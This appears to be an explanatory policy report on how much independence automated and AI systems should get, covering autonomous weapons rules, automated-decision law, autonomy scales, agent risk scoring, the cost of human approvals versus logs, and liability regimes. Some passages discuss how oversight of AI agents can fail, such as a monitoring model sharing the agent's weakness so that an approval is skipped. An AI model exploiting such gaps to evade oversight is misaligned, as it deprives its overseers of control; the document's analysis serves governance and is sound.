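Weapons are the hardest case because the harm is often death and the pressure to act quickly is intense. Critics object to autonomous weapons on two grounds. Some say that machines cannot yet tell civilians from fighters or judge whether an attack would cause excessive civilian harm, an objection that better technology could answer. Others, including the Holy See, hold that it is wrong for a machine to decide whether a person lives or dies, however advanced the machine is.

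The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. The directive bans neither kind, but it requires realistic testing, and autonomous weapons generally need approval from senior officials before development and again before use in the field. The deputy secretary of defense can waive that review if there is an urgent military need.

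A US government white paper from 2018 describes "appropriate" as a flexible term, because the right level of human judgement can differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. Human judgement can consist of a commander's decision about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and need not involve manual control.

A commander might release a drone at noon with orders to attack any armoured vehicle in a valley until six. At five it finds one that began carrying wounded civilians an hour earlier. The commander exercised judgement about the valley, the hours and the type of target, but not about this vehicle. The directive requires the drone to keep to limits of time and area that match the commander's intentions, and otherwise to stop or ask an operator. It doesn't specify how wide those limits may be before the commander's judgement at noon is no longer enough.

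The Pentagon's definitions also leave room for dispute. They depend on the operator's role, so a weapon that could choose its own targets still counts as semi-autonomous as long as an operator chooses them. Removing the operator might then take only a change in settings. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) calls for updating the definitions because people can't agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. US allies don't all use the American wording. The Cove, an Australian Army website, counts three formulations among Australia's coalition partners.

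The American wording may change soon. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum giving the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and requiring annual reviews. The deadline fell in early September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it. Senator Ruben Gallego warned that significantly weakening safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian harm (DefenseScoop, *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, 2026). The Pentagon also plans to have a new command for unmanned weapons operating by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026).

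Some senators want to require human control of autonomous weapons by law. The bill described in Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* would require human supervision, a way to intervene or stop the weapon, and records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The records would supplement human control, not replace it. But NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* points out that the bill doesn't describe what the human judgement should look like, so a commander could still argue that an earlier decision was enough.

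International talks have not produced a binding agreement on autonomous weapons. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. By November 2015, nine states had called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. Midway through the treaty's review conference in November 2026, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favor of some kind of binding agreement (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The conference still ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty because of opposition from the United States and Russia, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The parties decide by consensus, so a few states can block a proposal that most others support.

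### Automated decisions about individuals

European data-protection law comes closer to guaranteeing a human decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, covers decisions made solely by automated means that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. One of the regulation's examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. People have a right not to be subject to such a decision unless it is necessary for a contract with them, authorised by law, or based on their explicit consent. Where an organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must still let people obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the outcome.

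The GDPR restricts some decisions based "solely" on automated processing, and a company could try to evade this by having an employee confirm every automated result. European data-protography authorities say that this counts as human involvement only if the employee has the authority and competence to change the decision. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. Otherwise, the agency could have said that it only calculated a number, and the lender could have said that a person made the decision.

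The United Kingdom kept Article 22 after leaving the EU but has since replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations there can now make most significant decisions by software alone without meeting one of the three exceptions. They must tell people about the decision, let them respond, and offer human intervention and a way to contest it. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health, religion or ethnic origin. The Act also defines a solely automated decision as one without meaningful human involvement, so a token approval shouldn't count as involvement.

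Under the EU rule, a person takes part in the decision unless an exception applies, while the UK rule generally lets software decide first and brings in a person if someone objects. The change may seem small to someone refused a loan, because both systems often give them a right to ask for a person. But it makes British law rely more on records, since a person who reviews a decision later needs to know what information the software used. Review on request also helps only people who realise they can object, and it may come too late for a tenant who loses a home while waiting.

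On 30 November 2026, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham urged nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. In the announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*, the Prime Minister's Office says Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" that would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

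That doesn't contradict the 2025 Act, since a country could let software refuse loans and still insist that people control how AI develops. But a promise that humans will always be in control leaves open which decisions a person has to make and when, much as the Pentagon's "appropriate levels" does.

### When a person would be too slow

One objection to requiring a person to approve decisions as they are made is that some systems are useful only because they act faster than people. A ship's defences may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile. Airliners carry systems that detect a likely collision and coordinate avoidance manoeuvres with the other aircraft. If an operator had to approve each response, the missile might hit or the aircraft might collide before the approval came.

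Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reply that the human decision can come earlier. In a split-second emergency, pilots normally defer to the collision-avoidance system, though they can override it. Before the flight, they have a duty to check, or have someone else check, that their equipment will let them do what they ought to do. If they neglect that duty and later can't avoid a crash, they are responsible because they missed the check. If the fault was in the design and they couldn't have found it, the designers may be responsible.

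Directive 3000.09 similarly exempts certain supervised defensive weapons from the senior review if they protect crewed ships, vehicles or bases against sudden attacks and target objects rather than people. People can make most of the moral judgement in such cases beforehand, because there is little to weigh when a missile is heading for a ship. A man carrying a rifle through a village is harder to judge in advance, since he might be a fighter, a farmer or someone trying to surrender.

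The reply concedes that nobody decides on the individual shot. It also needs firm limits, because speed is an advantage in most kinds of fighting, and once one side automates its attacks, the other can claim that its own people have become too slow. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven themselves warn that the military value of speed may influence how much human judgement armies consider acceptable. Supporters of human decisions can accept automatic defence against missiles without accepting automatic attacks on people, but they have to defend that distinction on moral grounds, since the argument from speed applies to both.

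### What it costs to wait for a person

Another objection is that human decisions are expensive and sometimes worse than automated ones. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that robots can defuse bombs that would otherwise endanger people, and that tiredness, hunger or a bad mood doesn't change how agents treat customers. If a welfare office makes 100,000 decisions a year and an official spends 15 minutes on each, the decisions take 25,000 hours, or about 15 full-time jobs. Applicants have to wait while officials work through the cases.

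The office could reduce this work by reserving for officials only the decisions that hurt someone. Software could grant benefits, while officials decided every proposed refusal. If one application in ten led to a proposed refusal, the work would fall to 2,500 hours. The software would wrongly grant some benefits, which would cost the office money but would not leave anyone without an income. This protects applicants only if the officials consider each case properly. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) address the separate question of how often reviewers catch mistakes.

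Keeping a decision with a person is harder to justify when more people would die as a result. Suppose that, out of every thousand dangerous bleeds on emergency brain scans, software missed 10 and doctors missed 15. Letting the doctor's reading decide would leave five more patients undiagnosed. Anyone who wants human decisions mainly to prevent irreversible harm should prefer the software here. Someone who believes that patients have a claim to a human decision could still object, but it would be strange to insist on one for the patients' benefit when it makes them more likely to die.

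Consent partly solves this problem. Patients could choose the software, much as Article 22 lets people agree to an automated decision. But a pedestrian can't consent before a self-driving car makes a decision that affects them, so consent can't cover everyone at risk.

The case for a human decision is therefore much stronger for some tasks than for others. A scan either shows a bleed or it doesn't, and everyone involved wants it read correctly. Whether to release a prisoner early depends partly on how to weigh remorse, punishment and the safety of others. Software might predict reoffending better than a parole board, but a better prediction would not settle how much risk the public should accept for one person's freedom.

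## The case for fitting independence to the risks

Reading a brain scan and releasing a prisoner early are so different that one rule on automated systems' independence would probably be wrong for at least one of them. Some people therefore hold that an organisation should set a system's independence separately for each use, and often for each action, according to how much damage a mistake could do and how easily someone could repair it.

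Supporters of this approach argue that the harm caused by mistakes and the effort required for human approval vary enormously between tasks. A clerk can fix a wrongly filed document in a minute, but a wrong command in a chemical plant might kill someone. A single rule for both would be either too strict for the filing system to be useful or dangerously loose for the plant. People's attention is also limited, so an employee who has approved 200 trivial requests in a morning may not check an important one carefully.

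*An Autonomy-Aware Metamodel for Human-AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (Hasan, Kulonen and colleagues, 2026) defines the level of autonomy as a function of the task, the context and the rules by which people and software share the work. The level is therefore set for each assignment, and one agent can have several levels on the same day. The email agent would be an example if it could look up records alone but not send messages. Hasan and colleagues have only worked through one example on paper, a tool for analysing software requirements, which shows that autonomy can be described this way but not that doing so leads to better decisions.

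### Scales of independence

Adjusting a system's independence requires a way to describe it, and the best-known scale comes from underwater robotics. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied remotely operated vehicles with arms and sensors, and described ten ways to divide a job between a person and a computer.

| Level | Division of the work |
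|---|---|
| 1 | The person does everything up to handing the computer a job to carry out |
| 2 | The computer lists the options |
| 3 | The computer lists the options and suggests one |
| 4 | The computer chooses an action, which the person may or may not carry out |
| 5 | The computer chooses an action and carries it out if the person approves |
| 6 | The computer chooses an action and carries it out unless the person stops it in time |
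| 7 | The computer does the whole job and always reports afterwards |
| 8 | The computer does the whole job and reports if someone asks |
| 9 | The computer does the whole job and reports if it decides the person should know |
| 10 | The computer decides whether to do the job at all, and whether to report it |

If an employee doesn't respond because they are at lunch, the email waits at level 5 and goes out at level 6. Levels 7, 8 and 9 differ only in how the system reports what it has done, so a person's access to information afterwards was already part of how this almost fifty-year-old scale measured independence. An agent with a complete log that anyone can consult is at about level 8, while one that chooses which of its actions to log is closer to level 9.

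Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected. One weakness of the levels is that a single number cannot describe a system that gathers information alone but never acts alone. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four functions and grades each separately: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The email agent might score high on the first two, lower on choosing a reply and lowest on sending it.

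They also proposed criteria for choosing the grades. Designers should first consider how automation affects the people who remain involved, such as their workload and skills, and then the system's reliability and the consequences of its errors. Automation changes a person's job as well as removing part of it. An employee who no longer looks up customer records may gradually lose the knowledge needed to spot a bad draft, so automating the early steps can weaken the final approval.

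*Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from the engineering standards body SAE International, defines six levels of driving automation, from 0 to 5. A person drives at levels 0 to 2, with increasing help on steering and speed. At levels 3 to 5, the system performs the whole driving task. A level 3 car may ask the person to take over. A level 4 car must reach a safe stop by itself, but it drives only under set conditions, such as in one city in dry weather. A level 5 car has no such limits.

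A level 4 car may drive itself only under set conditions, and loses that permission at the city boundary, which fits the view that independence should depend on use. But the level doesn't measure danger, since a shuttle at walking pace and a lorry at motorway speed can both be at level 4. A person may also be helping or driving remotely when the driver's seat is empty. SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), an interview about that year's revision, describes the treatment of remote assistance and remote driving as one of the more important changes.

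The scales define the same level differently. Level 3 can mean a car that drives itself until it signals for help or, for Zheng and colleagues, an agent that carries out several steps under supervision. In one of the scales that Lassiter and Bent compare, it means an equal partnership between a person and an AI system. A contract that allows "level 3 autonomy" without naming the scale therefore gives people very little to check a system against.

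### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues name each of their five levels after the user's role. They list the controls each level must have, but mention activity logs as a means of auditing only at level 5. An auditor needs to know whether and how the user used each level's controls, so the last column of this table is inferred from them.

| Level and role | How the user controls the agent | Record an auditor would need |
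|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Plans the work and invokes the agent or approves its actions | The request, the agent's output and what the user did with it |
| 2. Collaborator | Edits the agent's work and can take over at any point | Who wrote or changed each part, and when control changed hands |
| 3. Consultant | Gives preferences and requests changes | Each version of the plan, the agent's questions and the user's answers |
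| 4. Approver | Approves consequential actions and resolves blockages | The conditions for asking, the information on the approval screen, the user's answer, and the actions that needed no approval |
| 5. Observer | Watches and can switch the agent off | Every action, its inputs and results, changes of plan, and any use of the switch |

Feng and colleagues illustrate the levels with one agent, whose model and tools stay the same, and one request, to explain the effect of generative AI on the US economy since 2022. At level 1, the user is an operator who does the research while the agent suggests searches. At level 2, the user is a collaborator who might assign the reading to the agent and do the data analysis themselves. At level 3, the agent asks which literature to explore further. At level 4, it interrupts mainly to ask for passwords and confirm the format of the report. At level 5, it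 delivers a finished report.

Suppose the report contains a wrong figure. At level 2, it is hard to establish whether the user or the agent put it there, since both could edit the document. At level 4, the log would show that the user approved the report, but the approval covered only the format, so it doesn't show that anyone checked the figure. The record probably grows with autonomy, but responsibility may be hardest to assign at the middle levels, where people and software have mixed their contributions.

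Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026), in *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents*, recommend keeping the same minimum record at every level of independence, even the lower levels where a person is watching. Their agents pass through four stages, from giving advice to acting alone within set policies, and human participation declines along the way. The minimum record covers changes in the agent's state, its activity, its decisions and requests for help, and its exchanges with people. They want each promotion to depend on demonstrated reliability, which requires records from the earlier stages.

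### What should move a permission up or down

The size of the possible harm, including the number of people affected, matters most. At ExxonMobil, Zheng and colleagues begin with the highest level of autonomy that a system's abilities make feasible and ask whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, they move down a level and ask again. At the lowest level, a person starts each task and can correct its result directly. If the risk is too high even there, the company has to redesign the system before using it.

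The next consideration is reversibility, which Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, describe as a property of the action, regardless of who authorised it. A manager's approval doesn't make a payment easier to recover. Engineers can sometimes change an action to make it easier to reverse. For example, an agent can write its changes to a draft, which someone can discard, and the official record stays untouched until a person or another process accepts the draft. Safin and Balta call this write staging.

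Whether an action is reversible also depends on the context. Anthropic counts a customer email as irreversible, but Safin and Balta class the emails in one of their cases as reversible. Their agent sorts a public body's incoming documents and emails each one to the responsible department. If a document reaches the wrong department, the staff there can pass it on. The same tool should have a stricter setting if it sends the documents to members of the public.

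A fast system can do more damage before anyone reacts, but making it wait for approval may remove the reason for using it. One solution is to limit its access instead of its speed. Safin and Balta give the example of an agent that continuously scans new legislation and posts briefings on an internal dashboard. It can run almost unattended because it cannot alter official records. More generally, they think a system with more autonomy should usually have less power to change things.

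The longer an error goes unnoticed, the more harm it does. An agent that sends 60 emails an hour, eight hours a day, with one in a hundred wrong, makes about 24 mistakes in a five-day week. If someone noticed the fault within an hour, the agent would probably have sent at most one bad email. *Recursive Governance* (2026) builds this delay into a five-point scale of agent autonomy. At grade 3 a person reviews log summaries every day, and at grade 5 nobody reviews individual actions. Daily review can limit the damage to about a day's work if the reviewer recognises the mistake.

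The quality of the record affects how well a company can notice mistakes and undo them. If an agent wrongly changes 3,000 customers' addresses, an entry that reads "address updated" shows the company which accounts to examine, but the log must also contain the old addresses for the company to restore them. A record can therefore be good enough for an audit but not for repair. A company that protects privacy by keeping only fingerprints of its data, for example, could prove that an address had changed but could not change it back.

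These factors can also justify removing a check. In Safin and Balta's document-sorting case, an expert at first had to confirm every classification. As accuracy improved, the designers dropped that step and sent an expert only the items the software had classified with low confidence. They kept a written justification for every item, which preserved the audit trail. Safin and Balta don't give the error rates or the confidence threshold, so readers can't judge whether the designers dropped the step at the right time.

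### A scheme that scores agents

Several groups have tried to turn such factors into a procedure. Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, published one in July 2026. An assessor gives an agent 1, 2 or 3 points on each of twelve dimensions:

- **Freedom and power to act:** autonomy, scope of decisions, authority to act, and control over other agents.
- **Spread of harm:** number of systems within reach, number of people a failure could affect, reversibility, and whether errors can feed into later actions.
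- **Data:** sensitivity, length of memory, ways for data to leave, and harm from combining individually harmless pieces.

Any score of 3 puts an agent in the high-risk tier, as does level 5 on Feng and colleagues' scale. An agent whose highest score is 2 is medium risk, and one that scores only 1s is normally low risk. Each tier has its own controls. Low-risk agents need documentation and audit logs, for example, while high-risk agents may need outside validation, continuous monitoring and board approval.

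Liu and colleagues scored typical examples of seven kinds of agent, including these five:

| Kind of agent | Dimensions scoring 3 | Average score | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge assistant | None | 1.17 | Medium |
| Transaction agent | None | 1.25 | Medium |
| Decision support | Data sensitivity | 1.42 | High |
| Physical agent, such as a self-driving car | Autonomy, authority to act, people affected, reversibility | 1.92 | High |
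| Tool-using agent | Systems within reach, ways for data to leave | 2.08 | High |

Letting the highest score decide prevents low scores on other dimensions from offsetting one serious danger. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the rule may seem too strict, but argue that early warnings encourage developers to build safeguards. Their rules also mention an average score of 1.5, but this has no effect because an average can reach 1.5 only if some dimension scores at least 2, which already makes the agent medium risk.

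The rule separates agents rather coarsely. None of the seven examples is low risk, and four are high risk. The email agent would also be high risk, because it scores 3 for using an outside service and 3 for sending data outside the company. It would stay in that tier even if an employee approved every message, because a lower autonomy score cannot cancel the other two. A better log wouldn't change the tier either, because no dimension measures log quality. ARC is useful for deciding how closely to govern an agent, but much less useful for deciding whether to remove an approval.

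The transaction agent example shows how much a risk rating depends on the assessor. Liu and colleagues describe such agents as making purchases and payments, yet they give theirs 1 for authority to act, the score for systems that only read or advise. Their rubric gives 3 for full authority to carry out transactions, which would make the agent high risk. They say the scores are illustrative and that different users may reach different results, but this difference is large and concerns the main thing the agent does.

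### When an approval is worth its cost

A calculation can weigh a record directly against an approval. The following illustration is the report's own and uses made-up numbers. Let

- p be the chance that an action is wrong,
- H be the harm if it is,
- r be the share of that harm that a record allows people to undo,
- q be the share of errors that a reviewer catches,
- a be the cost of one approval.

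Without approval, the expected loss from each action is p × (1 − r) × H, the chance of an error times the harm that remains after any repair. A reviewer prevents a share q of that loss. An approval therefore pays for itself if

a < p × q × (1 − r) × H.

Suppose an agent issues refunds. One in a hundred is wrong (p = 0.01), a wrong one does $100 of harm, and a reviewer catches 60% of the errors (q = 0.6). An approval takes an employee a minute and costs $0.50. Without a usable record, r is 0 and the right-hand side is $0.60, so the approval saves slightly more than it costs. With a record good enough to undo 90% of the harm (r = 0.9), the right-hand side falls to $0.06 and the approval costs more than it saves. The total expected cost of each refund, including any approval, is as follows.

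| | No approval | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| No usable record (r = 0) | $1.00 | $0.90 |
| Good record (r = 0.9) | $0.10 | $0.54 |

The cheapest choice is to keep a good record and not require approval, as long as the record costs less than about $0.80 per refund. The record doesn't need to be especially good to replace approval, because with these numbers approval no longer saves more than it costs once people can use the record to undo a sixth of the harm.

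Now suppose the action could do $100,000 of irreversible harm. Then r is 0 with or without a record and the right-hand side is $600, so the company should keep the approval however good its log is. Even a reviewer who caught only 5% of errors would prevent $50 of expected loss for $0.50. Approval still leaves an expected loss of $400 per action, so the company should also ask whether the agent should do this job at all.

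A record might still help indirectly by showing that errors are very rare. If each error costs $100,000, approval is worth its cost unless fewer than about one action in 120,000 is wrong. By a common statistical rule of thumb, a company would need to see roughly 360,000 actions in a row without a mistake to be 95% confident that errors are this rare. An agent that handles a thousand such actions a day could reach this number in a year, but one that handles ten a week would need centuries.

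### How far to trust the numbers

Critics can fairly say that the inputs are guesses. If one refund in ten were wrong instead of one in a hundred, the approval would be worth $0.60 even with the good record, and the company would have been wrong to remove it. Some inputs may not be numbers. People who believe that a prisoner has a claim to be heard by someone accountable won't accept a dollar value for H.

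Supporters can reply that every permission rests on such guesses, and that writing them down lets others dispute them. A company can begin by requiring approvals, use the log to count the wrong actions, and then recalculate. The decision also often stays the same even when the inputs are far off. In the $100,000 case, the approval was worth 1,200 times its cost, so the estimate of p could be a thousand times too high without changing the decision. Close cases such as the refunds need better data, but a wrong choice there costs less per action. This reply doesn't address claims that have no price, and someone who accepts such claims would have to exclude those decisions from the calculation before it begins.

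Small actions can add up to a large harm. An agent that makes 10,000 refunds a day with the good record still loses about $1,000 a day. The harder cases are those in which actions do more harm together than the sum of their separate harms. An agent might answer a thousand questions about a company's customers, each harmless, and between them reveal who has a serious illness. Scoring each answer separately would miss this. ARC has a dimension for such combinations, and Zheng and colleagues assess a group of agents as one system, since together they can do things that none of them can do alone. A company can also limit the total, for example by requiring approval after $5,000 of refunds in a day. That works well for money but less well for information, because it is hard to know which answer, combined with earlier ones, will reveal something private.

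Errors may also occur together. If an agent makes 10,000 refunds a day and each has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, there will be between 70 and 130 errors on nearly every day. If a faulty update instead makes every refund wrong on one day in a hundred, the average is the same, but all 10,000 errors occur at once. A team that can reverse a hundred refunds a day would be overwhelmed, so r would fall sharply when the company most needed it to be high.

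The agent's mistakes can also be correlated with failures of the check. In Cheng and colleagues' example of an email agent, a language model reads the agent's progress notes to decide whether it is time for human approval. If that model shares a weakness with the one that writes the emails, the same confusing request could lead to both a bad email and a skipped approval. A company should therefore measure q on its agent's real mistakes, which may be more convincing than errors planted by testers.

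A company can reduce this risk by trying an update on 1% of refunds first, stopping automatically when refunds rise sharply, and using a different kind of software for the check. These measures don't help much if thousands of companies rely on the same model and it fails for all of them on the same day. Each company might have judged its own risk correctly, but none would have counted the effect of failing together.

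Perhaps the most serious weakness is that deployers grade their own systems. A lower tier means fewer controls, which gives them a reason to score low, and the transaction agent case suggests that a score can easily come out low even when nobody has anything to gain. *Recursive Governance* would have the business unit score an agent's possible harm from 1 to 10 and the chief risk officer, or a delegate, countersign the score. The countersignature helps, but the business unit and the risk officer are still part of the same company.

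Feng and colleagues propose that a government agency, non-profit organisation or company certify agents' autonomy levels. The developer would give this outside certifier a working agent and evidence that it stays within a certain level. The certifier would run its own private tests, then issue a certificate stating the highest level at which the agent may operate. The certificate would cover one set of tools and one environment, and the developer would have to renew it after changing either.

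The suggested test doesn't quite fit the proposal. It starts the agent without help and adds human involvement until the agent succeeds at its tasks, so an agent that succeeds alone counts as level 5. This measures how much help the agent needs, which can be very little even if its designers make it ask permission for every step. A certificate would also establish only the agent's level, not whether that level suits the harm the agent could do.

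An outside examiner could correct a careless score, but the deployer would still have a reason to count only its own losses. Suppose that when an insurer's agent wrongly cancels a policy, the insurer loses $100 and the customer loses $10,000. With the error rate, reviewer and good record from the refund example, each approval saves the insurer an average of $0.06 but costs it $0.50, so the insurer would stop requiring approval. With the customer's loss included, each approval saves about $6. An insurer that had to compensate the customer in full would have a reason to keep requiring approval.

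## The case for fixing responsibility in advance

Some lawyers and economists would have the law settle in advance who pays when an automated system does harm, then let whoever pays decide how much independence to give the system and what records to keep. They would rely mainly on the payer's incentive to avoid losses. For example, an insurer that has to pay for losses its automated agent causes customers will consider those losses when deciding what the agent may do alone.

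A company that runs an agent can find out far more easily than a regulator how often the agent fails, whether an approval step catches anything and which log entries its engineers use. If the company bears the cost of every accident, it saves money on each safeguard that prevents more harm than it costs and loses money on the rest. It therefore has a reason to choose safeguards well, and nobody needs to write a list of compulsory approvals and log fields that may be out of date in a year. Victims can gain too, since a strict enough liability rule compensates them even if nobody learns why the agent failed.

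### What a court has to find out

*Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) compares how well the two main liability rules encourage people to reduce accident losses. In the usual model, a company spends x on care, an accident then has probability p(x), and the harm is h. The total cost to everyone is x + p(x)h. Under strict liability, the company pays all of it, so it chooses the x that minimizes the total. Under negligence, it pays for the harm only if it spent less on care than the court requires. If the court requires the level that minimizes the total cost, the company does best to spend exactly that.

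Here is an illustration with made-up yearly figures, in which an accident does $1 million of harm and the court requires the automatic check.

| Safeguard | Cost | Chance of accident | Expected harm | Company's expected cost, strict liability | Company's expected cost, negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 10% | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Automatic check | $25,000 | 3% | $30,000 | $55,000 | $25,000 |
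| Check and human approval | $60,000 | 2% | $20,000 | $80,000 | $60,000 |

The company installs the automatic check under either rule, but a court has much less to find out under strict liability. It needs to know only how much harm there was and what caused it. A negligence court must also estimate what each safeguard costs and how far it reduces the risk, and establish whether the company was running the check on the day of the accident. Hindsight makes the estimate harder. In an example from *Legal Theory*, an introduction to the economics of law, a fire does $10,000 of damage, but the expected loss beforehand was only $100. A court that looked only at the fire would wrongly blame someone for not spending $9,999 to prevent it.

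A central point of *Strict Liability versus Negligence* is that strict liability affects how much a company does as well as how carefully it does it. Suppose the agent in the table earns the company $40,000 a year before the costs of safeguards and accidents. Under negligence, the company pays $25,000 for the check and keeps $15,000, so it has reason to run the agent even though the $30,000 of expected harm to other people exceeds its profit. Under strict liability, the company would pay for that harm too, raising its costs to $55,000, and it would switch the agent off. Letting an agent do more things alone is partly an increase in activity, so anyone who wants to allow wide independence without many rules has a good reason to prefer strict liability.

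Shavell deliberately left out legal costs, attitudes to risk and the fairness of who ends up with the money. Legal costs could matter a lot for agents. If an agent overcharges 10,000 customers by $100 each, the harm is again $1 million, but hardly anyone will sue over $100. Group lawsuits or fines might make the company pay, but the liability rule alone probably wouldn't.

### Why a careless company might keep no logs

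Under a negligence rule, a careless company has a reason not to keep logs. Suppose its agent has done $1 million of harm. Without logs, the victim has a 20% chance of proving that the company was at fault, so the company's expected bill is $200,000. With logs, the chance rises to 80% and the expected bill to $800,000, which leaves the company $600,000 worse off.

The missing logs also make carelessness cheaper. A company with no safeguard has a 10% chance of an accident each year, so without logs it expects to pay victims $20,000 a year. The automatic check costs $25,000, so the company will skip it. With logs, the company would expect to pay $80,000 a year, and the check would be worth buying.

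A careful company, by contrast, can use logs to show that it was running the check. If a court would wrongly blame it 10% of the time without logs and 2% with them, logs save it $80,000 per accident on average. Careful companies may therefore keep logs voluntarily, but victims most need logs from careless companies, which have the strongest reason not to keep them.

A court can reverse this incentive by presuming that a company was at fault if it doesn't produce logs. Suppose a careless company without logs rebuts the presumption 5% of the time. Its expected bill per accident is then as follows.

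| | No logs | Logs |
|---|---|---|
| Victim must prove fault | $200,000 | $800,000 |
| Court presumes fault if there are no logs | $950,000 | $800,000 |

Logs now save even the careless company $150,000, but only if a company without logs loses more often than one with them. If judges readily accepted excuses about storage failures and the company lost only 70% of the time, it would still be $100,000 better off without logs. Many courts already draw conclusions against a party that destroys evidence. The presumption must also cover companies that never made a log, since they have no log to destroy.

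### The European directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) puts a presumption of this kind into product liability law. It replaces rules from 1985 and treats software as a product, including AI systems that customers use over the internet. A victim doesn't have to show that the maker was careless, only that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused the harm. The directive therefore falls somewhat short of full strict liability.

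Suppose a home-care agent changes an elderly man's medication schedule and he becomes seriously ill. He sues the agent's maker and presents enough evidence to make his claim plausible, so the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. The case then depends on the maker's records.

| The maker's records | Effect on the claim |
|---|---|
| It hands over the logs | The man tries to prove the defect and its effect from them |
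| It has logs but withholds them | The court presumes a defect |
| The product cannot keep logs that the law requires | The court presumes a defect |
| It has no logs, and no law required any | The court presumes a defect or its effect only on other grounds, for example if proof is excessively difficult and the man shows that his version is likely |

Once the man has established a defect that typically causes illnesses like his, the court also presumes that it caused his illness. The European Union says in its explanation of the directive that he would not need to explain an AI system's inner workings to show that proof was too difficult. The maker can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

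The weakness is in the last row. The duty to disclose covers only evidence that the maker has, so a maker that lawfully kept no logs doesn't breach it. The AI Act's logging duties will narrow this gap for high-risk AI systems, but they don't begin until December 2027 at the earliest.

A maker that designed a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable even if nobody programmed the harmful step. It may avoid liability by proving that scientific knowledge at the time didn't allow anyone to discover the defect. AI developers might well use this defence, since testers often can't anticipate what an agent will do. Countries may limit or remove the defence under certain conditions, and Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey, reports that Finland will continue to exclude it.

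The directive applies to products that go on the market from 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for countries to write it into national law. In late summer, Reed Smith found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so. Twelve countries had drafts, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no known progress. Products already on sale stay under the 1985 rules, but a substantial software update counts as putting a new product on the market, so many existing agents could come under the directive fairly soon.

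The directive mostly concerns makers. A company that only uses someone else's agent is not liable under it, but a company that builds an agent for its own use counts as a maker, as does one that substantially modifies another company's agent and then puts it into service. The directive covers only some harms to individuals: death, physical or psychological injury, damage to private property, and the loss of private data. It excludes data leaks and purely financial losses, so the customer in the email case would have to rely on data-protection law instead.

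Because the directive excludes financial losses, contracts often determine who bears them. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves its clients to bear the losses its AI agent causes. This fixes responsibility in advance, but it puts the cost on clients, who can limit how they use the agent but can't repair it. The directive forbids makers to contract out of their liability to victims, but only for the harms it covers.

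A companion proposal from 2022 would have made it easier to sue over AI under national negligence rules, including in cases against companies that use AI systems but don't make them. The European Commission withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, describes an October debate in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament asked for new liability rules. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, compared AI companies to the maker of an exploding phone charger, who has to pay for the damage. Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, replied that the AI Act is already a full rulebook. But the Act mainly regulates what companies do before anything goes wrong and does little to compensate people who are harmed. A stronger argument against new liability rules is that more lawsuits might discourage useful products.

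### Self-driving cars in Britain

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can authorise a car to drive itself only if a company, usually the manufacturer or software developer, has accepted responsibility for how it drives. The company must be of good repute and in good financial standing. While the car is driving itself, the person in the driver's seat can't be prosecuted for the way it drives, but they must take over if the car issues a valid request. Regulators can fine the company or withdraw the authorisation, and the company commits a crime if it withholds important safety information or gives false information.

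The 2024 Act deals with safety and offences, while an earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, deals with compensation. If an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer pays the victims directly and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer or anyone else responsible. This leaves the insurer, rather than an injured pedestrian, to find out whether a sensor or a software update was to blame. Unlike the pedestrian, the insurer has expert staff and enough similar cases to make the investigation worthwhile.

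The 2024 Act became law in May of that year, but its main scheme depends on further regulations. In 2025 the government said it aimed to have the full scheme working in the second half of 2027. Although the scheme makes a company clearly responsible for the car, Parliament did not rely on liability alone and also required the government to authorise the car first.

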